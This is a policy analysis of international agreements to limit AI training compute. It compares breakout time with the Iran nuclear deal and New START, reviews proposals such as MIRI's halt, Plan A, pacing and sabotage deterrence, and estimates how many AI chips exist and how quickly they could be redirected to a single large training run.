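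The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the whole approach. It says that treating AI as a countable class of weapons is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries are competing over the industries behind it. This objection is strong against limiting AI as a whole but weaker against limiting large training runs, since uranium also has major civilian uses and states still count it.

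The objection is a real problem for a limit expressed as one number. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium will be as useful for a bomb in 2040 as it was in 2015, but a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP will probably produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. Daley adds that some models can gain new abilities without further training by using more compute to answer each question.

### How the Iran deal measured breakout time

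The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers is the closest thing to a treaty built around breakout time. Negotiators used the term to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs need about 90%.

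JINSA (2022), a critic of the deal, lists the four quantities that determine breakout time: the size of the uranium stockpile, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. If there is enough uranium to start with, the relationship is roughly

**breakout time = enrichment work remaining ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per month)**

The Washington Institute estimated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running before the deal would need six to seven months to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, or three months starting from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium. By these figures, more than half of the work of enriching uranium to weapons-grade is done by the time it reaches 3.5%. Iran also had nearly 9,000 idle centrifuges, and switching them on would have cut the time to between four and six weeks.

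The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* gives the official estimate before the deal as two to three months. The deal changed all four quantities. It capped the stockpile at 300 kg, down from more than 7,000, and the enrichment level at 3.67%. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its least capable type. US officials estimated that Iran would then need at least a year, and that this would remain true for a decade.

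Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that negotiators could also have reached a one-year breakout time by allowing Iran more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges. They chose a year to give other countries time to organize a response. JINSA thinks less than two months might be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

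The margin shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites official estimates that it was as little as one week in March 2022 and probably less than a week in May 2025. Returning to the deal would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. An AI developer would likewise keep what it had learned from a forbidden program, even if it later deleted the model.

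Each part of the calculation has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Iran deal | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | Chips available for the run | Chips doing other work may be available too |
| Work per centrifuge | Peak speed × share of peak achieved | The share depends on interconnect and software |
| Uranium stockpile and its enrichment level | Existing models, training data and research results | Easy to copy and hard to inspect |
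| Enriched uranium needed for one bomb | FLOP needed for a dangerous capability | Nobody knows the number, and better algorithms reduce it |
| Building the weapon | Testing and deploying the model | The time needed depends on the intended use |

The hardware entries are the easiest to estimate. Suppose a state can assign 100,000 H100s to a forbidden run and gets 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days. It would take about two weeks if the state already had a model that made half of that training unnecessary, or about ten days if it instead found algorithms that were three times as efficient. An inspector would count the same number of chips in all three cases.

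Even for Iran, breakout time was an imperfect measure. The estimates assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. They also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that this would take about a year, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 2023 that it would take several months. Another State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and winning political support for the deal. An official breakout time for AI might be useful in the same way, as a shared measure that both sides know is rough.

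Any such estimate also depends on inspectors' continued access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israeli and US airstrikes. It estimates that Iran still has about 441 kg of uranium gas enriched to up to 60%, which would need relatively little further enrichment for a bomb. But inspectors have been unable to visit the damaged sites, and Legis1 reports that the program's status was still unclear in July 2026.

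### Warheads held in reserve

Nuclear arms control also had to deal with spare capacity. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Both countries kept other warheads in storage and had missiles with room for more. After the treaty expired in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimated that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if the two countries filled every available space with a warhead.

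Neither country could deploy its whole reserve of warheads at once. The United States has up to 800 weapons for its bombers, and crews could load the hundreds stored at bomber bases within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port. Putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. Each country's total reserve is therefore much larger than what it could use in a surprise breakout, and the same is probably true of spare compute.

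New START limited the means of delivering warheads but not the warheads in storage. It allowed each side 800 launchers, including those not in use, to prevent a quick expansion. It also prohibited systems designed for rapid reloading, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The small pods that Scher and Thiergart suggest would apply the same idea to AI, since states would keep their chips but not the interconnect for large training runs.

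Two rivals lived with these reserves for 15 years, which is some evidence that spare capacity doesn't always make restraint unstable. But extra warheads are worth less to a country that can already destroy its opponent. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, conditions that a race for a lasting AI monopoly might not offer. The nuclear reserves still caused concern. In the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiations, warns that Russia could quickly pull ahead in a race to load reserve warheads onto missiles.

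### What inspections give away

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money and inspectors could catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A deal needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state would be unsafe if its rival later used the information against it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

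Their model shows how much transparency a deal needs. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state will comply if

[*λ* + *q*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *q* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, all of which could go to rewarding compliance. *G* is the value of being newly armed, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

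A state with redeployable compute has already bought the chips, so cheating is cheap and may also succeed sooner. Suppose *S* is 1, *G* is 3, and *λ* and *k* are both 0.1. To deter cheating, the rival needs an 11% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If cheating costs nothing (*k* = 0), it needs 22%. If the chance of success also doubles (*λ* = 0.2), it needs 50%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why an agreement on redeployable chips may need much closer inspection than one on weapons that take years to build.

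Closer inspection can be dangerous for the state that accepts it. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had abandoned its weapons programs while trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. To be fully convincing, inspections would have had to cover his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites to protect the regime, and senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were.

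Data centers have secrets of both kinds. Daley thinks that a monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how a leading AI company organizes its work, which sites support national security, and how quickly a state can mobilize its compute. That last fact would help a rival estimate breakout time, but it would be just as useful for planning an attack.

### How much doubt to accept

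In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than from seismology. The talks also stalled on other issues, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

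To limit training runs, governments would similarly have to decide how large a secret run inspectors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what a given system would detect, but they can't say whether a 90% chance of catching a breakout is enough. Opponents of an agreement could treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible. Opponents of the nuclear test ban did this with muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they made the most generous assumptions about how well it would work.

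A technically better monitoring system can make agreement harder. The AI tools that help inspectors find a forbidden run could also extract secrets from data that once seemed harmless. In Daley's account, a state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

The main reply is that engineers can design inspections that establish one fact and reveal little else. Nuclear negotiators did this in the 1980s. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, and the United States devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft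 covers that hid their technical details.

Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a jointly verified data center to check sensitive records without showing them to either side. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests simpler devices as well, such as sealed meters that report how much power chips use or how much data they exchange. Whether these measurements could distinguish training from permitted work is a separate question. The Board also warns that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data private while the chip processes it, is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

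This reply weakens Daley's argument but doesn't defeat it. Daley also wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets, and cites work that reduced leakage in six small verification tasks. Nobody has shown that such monitoring would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Time is also a problem, since scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. According to the Board, estimates for hardware that could verify AI agreements between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

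## What proposed agreements would do with the chips that exist

Hardware that can prove what a chip is computing may be years away. An agreement signed before then would have to specify what happens in the meantime to the millions of AI chips already running. The main proposals differ in how much of that compute they leave available for a breakout.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would gather the chips in monitored sites. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project would let both sides keep building, but would put each side's new data centers where the other can reach them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would move compute from risky research to other work. A fourth approach limits models and chips together so that a breakout always takes at least a set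 amount of time. A fifth relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no agreement about chips.

| Approach | Chips each side keeps | Main obstacle to a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and restrict | All of them, some switched off | Inspectors and limits on how chips run |
| Keep building under audit | A growing fleet | Auditors, and the loss of chips near the rival |
| Shift use | All of them, fully in use | Incentives to do other work |
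| Limit by breakout time | Fewer as algorithms improve | The distance from permitted to dangerous models |
| Threaten sabotage | All of them | Fear of attack |

### Gather the chips and restrict their use

MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover runs much smaller than those behind today's best models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms and data keep increasing how capable a model a run of a given size can produce.

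Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI explains the limit in notes to a similar treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about extinction risk from superintelligence. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but would take a long time to train a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

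Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI thinks governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving chips would take longer because the receiving sites may need more capacity. Governments could also work in stages, such as giving sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days to comply and sites with more than 10,000 another thirty. Staging would give inspectors time to improve their detection, but also give a state time to hide chips.

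Under Article VII of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It*, owners would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use the treaty's inspection agency can't verify, and inspectors would have to keep checking that it stays off. The agency could also limit the speed of chips or the links between them, to keep permitted inference separate from training.

How much compute an agreement leaves for a breakout depends mostly on how many chips stay on. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site where 100,000 H100s were serving customers, those chips could finish a 10²⁴-FLOP training run in about seven hours at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Developers passed that size years ago, so the run would produce nothing new, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about a month. Slow links between the chips would lengthen both times. Having the chips switched off beforehand would delay a run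 only by the time needed to restore power and restart the systems, unless inspectors had also removed parts.

Gathering chips into a few large sites helps both inspectors and a government that wants to cheat. Inspectors can watch these sites more easily than thousands of small ones, and MIRI adds that other countries could more easily destroy a persistent violator's chips. But the chips would still be in their owner's country, where the government could seize them just as easily.

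MIRI accepts that its agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up some beneficial AI and surrender the US lead, but argues that people could keep using today's models. This argument is weakest in the early years, when inspectors would have few reliable ways to check running chips and might have to order many of them switched off. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand a capable state. It hopes that adding this monitoring to existing chips would take one or two years once governments have located them.

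MIRI considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and regards a halt as the only adequate response. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that developers can reduce it while they continue their work, has little reason to accept the burdens of a halt.

### Keep building under audit

Plan A, previewed in Axios' *First look* (July 2026), is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing nearly all the existing ones and moving them to licensed data centers that both sides can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant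 humans. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, puts the initial cost of the verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

Proponents of adding chips during a slowdown favor it, even though it increases the overhang, mainly because chips are easier than ideas to keep away from a covert project. One proponent estimates that if all research code were public, about two-thirds of progress in algorithms and data would leak to covert projects in usable form. Only about a tenth of the progress from training compute would leak, because developers could keep most trained models secure. If compute provided half of all progress, and algorithms and data the other half, about 38% of the total would leak. If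 compute provided 80%, about 21% would leak.

Extra compute would also let developers accept a "safety tax", the efficiency lost by choosing a safer design. For example, they could ban models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, and use more chips to get the same ability from models that reason in words. More capable models could also do much of the safety research.

The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well, 50% with ten years of uniform compute caps and no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgments. They assume that people can safely get useful research out of AI systems near the top human level, an assumption MIRI rejects.

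Plan A treats the collapse of the deal as a bigger concern than secret projects. It estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years, which would be nearly 7% a year at a constant rate. It estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to. Plan A considers a successful covert project slightly worse than a breakdown, but not by enough to outweigh the difference in probability. A covert project would have only the few chips that inspectors missed, whereas a breakdown would free the whole audited fleet for use in an AI race.

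The proposal would make the growth in compute reversible if the deal broke down. Chips the United States adds after the deal would go to Mongolia, next to China, and China's would go to Canada. Neither country could defend its new data centers there, but each could destroy the equipment as it left so that the rival couldn't take it. Each side might also hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Afterwards both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance, roughly in proportion to the balance before the deal. The sites are meant to be close to the rival because, if they were farther away, the two countries might go to war over the chips, or the chips might survive because nobody thought an attack was worthwhile.

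If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, the fleet after two years would be 16 times its original size, and about 94% of it would be within the rival's reach. A government that broke the deal could lose all of that 94% and have roughly its original fleet left. In Gan's test of such a pause, fleet growth shortens the response window, so reliable destruction would remove much of the problem. But both sides would keep what they had learned in the meantime. Researchers could take better algorithms home, and a government that had secretly copied a trained model could run it on the remaining chips.

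A growing fleet also makes inspectors' work harder. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, they must account for 99.5% of a world fleet of 20 million but 99.95% of a fleet of 200 million.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Host governments could bargain over access, security guarantees and money. The plan does offer other countries data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but a country might still refuse to host a site designed to be destroyed in a crisis. The United States might refuse as well. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*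 (2026).

Friedman also doubts that vulnerability produces stability. The authors reply that each side would hold the other's chips hostage, so an attacker would lose its own new chips too. This works only if both sides can destroy the other's chips. A state that had secretly disabled the kill switches on its own chips could destroy its rival's and keep what it had built. That would give it a much larger first-strike advantage than if the chips had stayed at home. The two sides would also have to lose about equally, which would be hard to arrange if one had built several times as many chips as the other.

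### Shift compute to other work

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. They believed their employers were close to fully automating AI research. The following month, the Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the idea into a more specific proposal. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff either to inference and new applications or to safety research and society's defenses against misuse.

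IFP considers the case for this uncertain. It finds good evidence that AI is automating more and more research tasks, but less evidence that this is speeding up AI progress overall. It therefore favors preparations that would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small.

Pacing would cost companies the least of the proposals, since their chips would stay on and could earn money from customers. It would also leave the most compute available for a breakout. In Gan's example, a lab spends half its compute on capability research, and pacing could move that half to serving customers. The lab would still own every chip and could reverse the move. If it spent the extra revenue on more chips, its capacity for a breakout would grow.

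IFP's main response to reversal is to invest in verification. It recommends a consortium to build and test monitoring technology, a fully verifiable data center, and better ways for intelligence agencies to track another country's compute without that country's cooperation. It also wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the US lead. Slowing China's buildup would give the US more time to respond to a breakout, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate. Until monitoring technology exists, pacing is better suited to managing risks inside companies than to reassuring a rival state.

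Some politicians have proposed a cruder measure, a ban on AI data centers. IFP warns that a ban would slow useful applications along with research. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, argues that a ban would be inadequate because companies could build abroad and better algorithms would let existing data centers run stronger models. It gives the example of a model that may once have cost about $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73.

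### Set the limit by breakout time

A fixed FLOP limit gets weaker with every improvement in algorithms. A limit modeled on the Iran deal would instead keep each party a minimum time away from the dangerous capability.

A proposal from September 2026 would set that minimum at two to three years. It counts an AI system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. The long target allows for error, because a three-year estimate that was too high by a factor of three would still leave one year to respond.

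Such an agreement could limit both the most capable permitted model and the number of chips. A cheater would have a better starting point with a stronger model, but would progress more slowly with fewer chips. Negotiators might therefore consider allowing a given model and number of chips about as safe as allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone published a much better algorithm, the overseers could reduce the chip limit or order developers to delete their best models.

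In a simple version that considers only one training run, the limit on chips would be

**permitted chips = FLOP still needed ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × minimum breakout time)**

Suppose the minimum breakout time is two years, chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed and training a dangerous model would take another 10²⁶ FLOP. Each party could have only about 4,000 H100s. If training would take another 10²⁸ FLOP, each could have about 400,000. An algorithm that was three times as efficient would cut either number by two-thirds. Even 400,000 is only about 2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Large commercial fleets could therefore continue only if something else slowed a breakout, such as keeping networks too slow for training or placing chips near the rival.

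The approach is hard to apply because nobody knows which distance is right, and in these numbers a hundredfold uncertainty about the FLOP becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the chips. The distance is harder to estimate than for uranium because better AI helps researchers build its successor, so progress may be fastest over the last part of the distance. A defender of the approach could fairly reply that a fixed limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP also rests on a guess about what lies beyond it, and comes with no rule for changing the limit when the guess proves wrong.

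Lowering the limit later would be difficult too, because each time a government would have to give up chips or models that had been legal the day before, based on a disputed estimate. Deleting a model is also hard to verify, since a state could keep a copy on a few disks. If the developer has already released the model's parameters publicly, nobody can recall them.

### Threaten to sabotage a breakout

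The last approach, the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction of Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves the chips in place and tries to make a breakout pointless. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists its possible methods as cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, espionage, attacks on suppliers, and model tampering by insiders, who might be blackmailed.

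*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* uses a simulation to estimate how long the physical attacks would delay a country from training a superintelligent model. The simulation forecasts each country's compute and algorithms, removes the chips that a strike would destroy, and recalculates when the country could train the model. Destroying between half and 90% of a country's chips makes little difference, because most of the compute it will use doesn't exist yet. If a country's fleet was doubling every six months and it lost 90% of its chips but still received new ones on schedule, it would be back to its original number in under six months.

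Destroying chip factories can delay superintelligence nearly ten times as long. But it works best early, before there is much evidence that superintelligence is close, which is also when a government would find an attack hardest to justify. By the time the evidence arrives, the target country may already have most of the chips it needs. In the simulation, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

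Redeployable compute makes these attacks even less effective, because after a strike a government could take chips from other companies and give them to its leading AI lab. Suppose that lab uses 10% of the country's compute for research. A strike that destroys 90% of everyone's chips leaves it with 1% of the original total, but if it then receives nine-tenths of the surviving chips, it is back to 9%. In the simulation, a transfer on this scale, with every chip used for research instead of serving customers, nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. A weaker attack, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, could even help the leading lab if the US government responded by giving it more compute than it would otherwise have had.

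The simulation assumes that the attacked country keeps building at full speed. Investors and insurers might well refuse to fund or insure data centers that had become military targets, though a government might take over the cost. A less determined country would be delayed longer.

Escalation is a more serious problem, because a delay of several years would require strikes on dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. China would find this especially hard, because it would have more targets, has less ability to project force overseas and depends heavily on Nvidia chips from the same supply chain. The attacked country might also move its AI projects into hardened military facilities, which would make its chips harder to count in any later agreement.

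Hendrycks and colleagues hope to contain this risk by starting with less violent sabotage. That may be enough if the prospect of losing a year makes a government negotiate. The simulation leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic sanctions alone could deter a breakout. The physical attacks it covers delay a program by a few years at most, and they are the part of the threat most likely to start a war.

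### What governments have agreed

As of November 21, 2026, the United States and China had not announced any limits on training, counts of each other's chips or inspections. Their main agreement is to hold talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the talks would begin by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly the same except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

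Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and every proposal for a limit needs that agreement. But neither side would learn from this what the other's chips are doing. IFP wants Washington to also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

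When Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reported that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. He also said that he wanted China to receive only older American chips and would accept selling it none, but acknowledged that China could make its own. The two leaders are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

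## How much compute could be redirected, and how fast

Any limit that leaves commercial fleets running must account for how many chips they contain and how quickly their owners could redirect them. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute were probably using less than half of the world's running AI chips. Most of the other chips were also in use, so a government or company that wanted them would have had to take them from their existing users.

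### How many chips there are and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so *AI Chip Sales* infers them from revenues, prices and shipment reports for five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most chips, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

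Nobody has counted how many of those chips were running, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, which is every chip sold by September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running. The other four to eight million had been sold but were not yet in use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers was using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

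| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians total about 6.1 million. That is 38% of a running fleet of 16 million but 51% of a fleet of 12 million, so whether the share is under half depends partly on how long chips take to install. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could raise the share by as much as five percentage points.

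OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips using the power needs of the Nvidia chips on sale at the time. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, and if its fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. As a rough check, that implies a cost of about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, not far from the $2 that Epoch AI treats as typical. Google's and Meta's total compute is clearer than the share their AI labs get.

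That leaves roughly six to ten million running H100-equivalents with other users, including Google's cloud customers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements, smaller language model developers, and companies working on speech, images, biology or robots. Ownership is much more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. If OpenAI had taken over every running chip in the world, its compute would have grown seven- to ninefold.

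Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total sales would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s, equivalent to a tenth of all the compute sold by the end of 2025.

The leading labs' share is probably rising as well. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two labs that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would have about 80% of it within five years. There would be little compute left for a lab in that position to take from others. It could also start a breakout by reassigning its own chips, without displacing a cloud company's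 other customers.

### What China has

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Applied to the total at the end of 2025, that would be about 2 million H100-equivalents in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, has a higher estimate of 2.8 million, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the difference comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

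| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 450,000 |
| Made in China, mostly by Huawei | 900,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centers | 1,030,000 |

Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's share. The smuggled part is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000.

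China doesn't control the rented chips, so the cloud company or the host government could cut off access once it learned of a breakout. This seems a stronger reason to doubt that the chips could do large training runs than the one ChinaTalk gives, which is that they are too far from China. Distance seems a weak objection because chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, and can do that in Malaysia as well as in Beijing.

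A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrives at 2.8 million, starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do. It estimates that inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock, divides this by 55% to allow for idle chips, and adds 128,000 for training, which gives about 558,000. It then divides that total by 20%, a guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so the calculation allows for some of the idleness twice, and the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore about 2 million H100-equivalents in China, based mainly on the chip counts, with perhaps another million rented abroad.

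### Idle chips and busy ones

The 20% figure would mean four in five Chinese chips were idle, including new ones still in transit. ChinaTalk bases the figure on conversations and common estimates, gives a plausible range of 10% to 30%, and calls for more research. The figure is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of a large idle reserve.

Utilization figures are also easy to misread. A low percentage may mean that many chips are idle, or only that busy chips run at a fraction of their peak speed, in which case there are none to spare. Figures from companies that sell spare capacity need particular caution, since those companies benefit if people believe that many chips sit idle.

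Rental prices are better evidence, and they suggest a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. In November, its *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the pressure will be greatest for AI agents that work through long tasks. If owners had many good chips idle, they would normally rent them out, and prices would not rise this much.

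But rental prices don't reflect every chip. Some have no power yet, some are reserved under long contracts by customers who aren't fully using them, and some, like those that run Meta's feeds, never reach the rental market. All of these can exist during a shortage, though a shortage makes it unlikely that millions of installed, powered chips are sitting idle.

Most of the reserve in 2026 is therefore compute that is in use but could be redirected, and much of it is inside the labs. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. The inference half serves around a billion users, so redirecting it would disrupt their service. The research half would be easier to redirect, because a lab could stop its experiments, which use most of that compute, and put the chips into one run without interrupting service to customers.

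### A large training run in 17 days

Suppose a state or company assigns one million H100-equivalents to a single run. Each performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak, and the run achieves 35% of that:

**10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second**

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making it the largest known training run on Epoch's list. At 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the same amount of training would take about 17 days.

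Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the time for a run the size of Grok 4's to little more than a week if the chips still reached 35% of their peak speed, which is twice as high at 8 bits. Larger models would take longer. Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take about 12 weeks without the 8-bit speedup.

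Some individual sites are now large enough for such a run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 700,000. With the same speed and share of peak as before, the Grok 4 run would take:

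| Chips | H100-equivalents | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 204 |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 55 |
| New Carlisle | 700,000 | 24 |
| Half of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 19 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 14 |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 9 |

The last row is only a theoretical minimum, because those chips differ widely and sit in many places.

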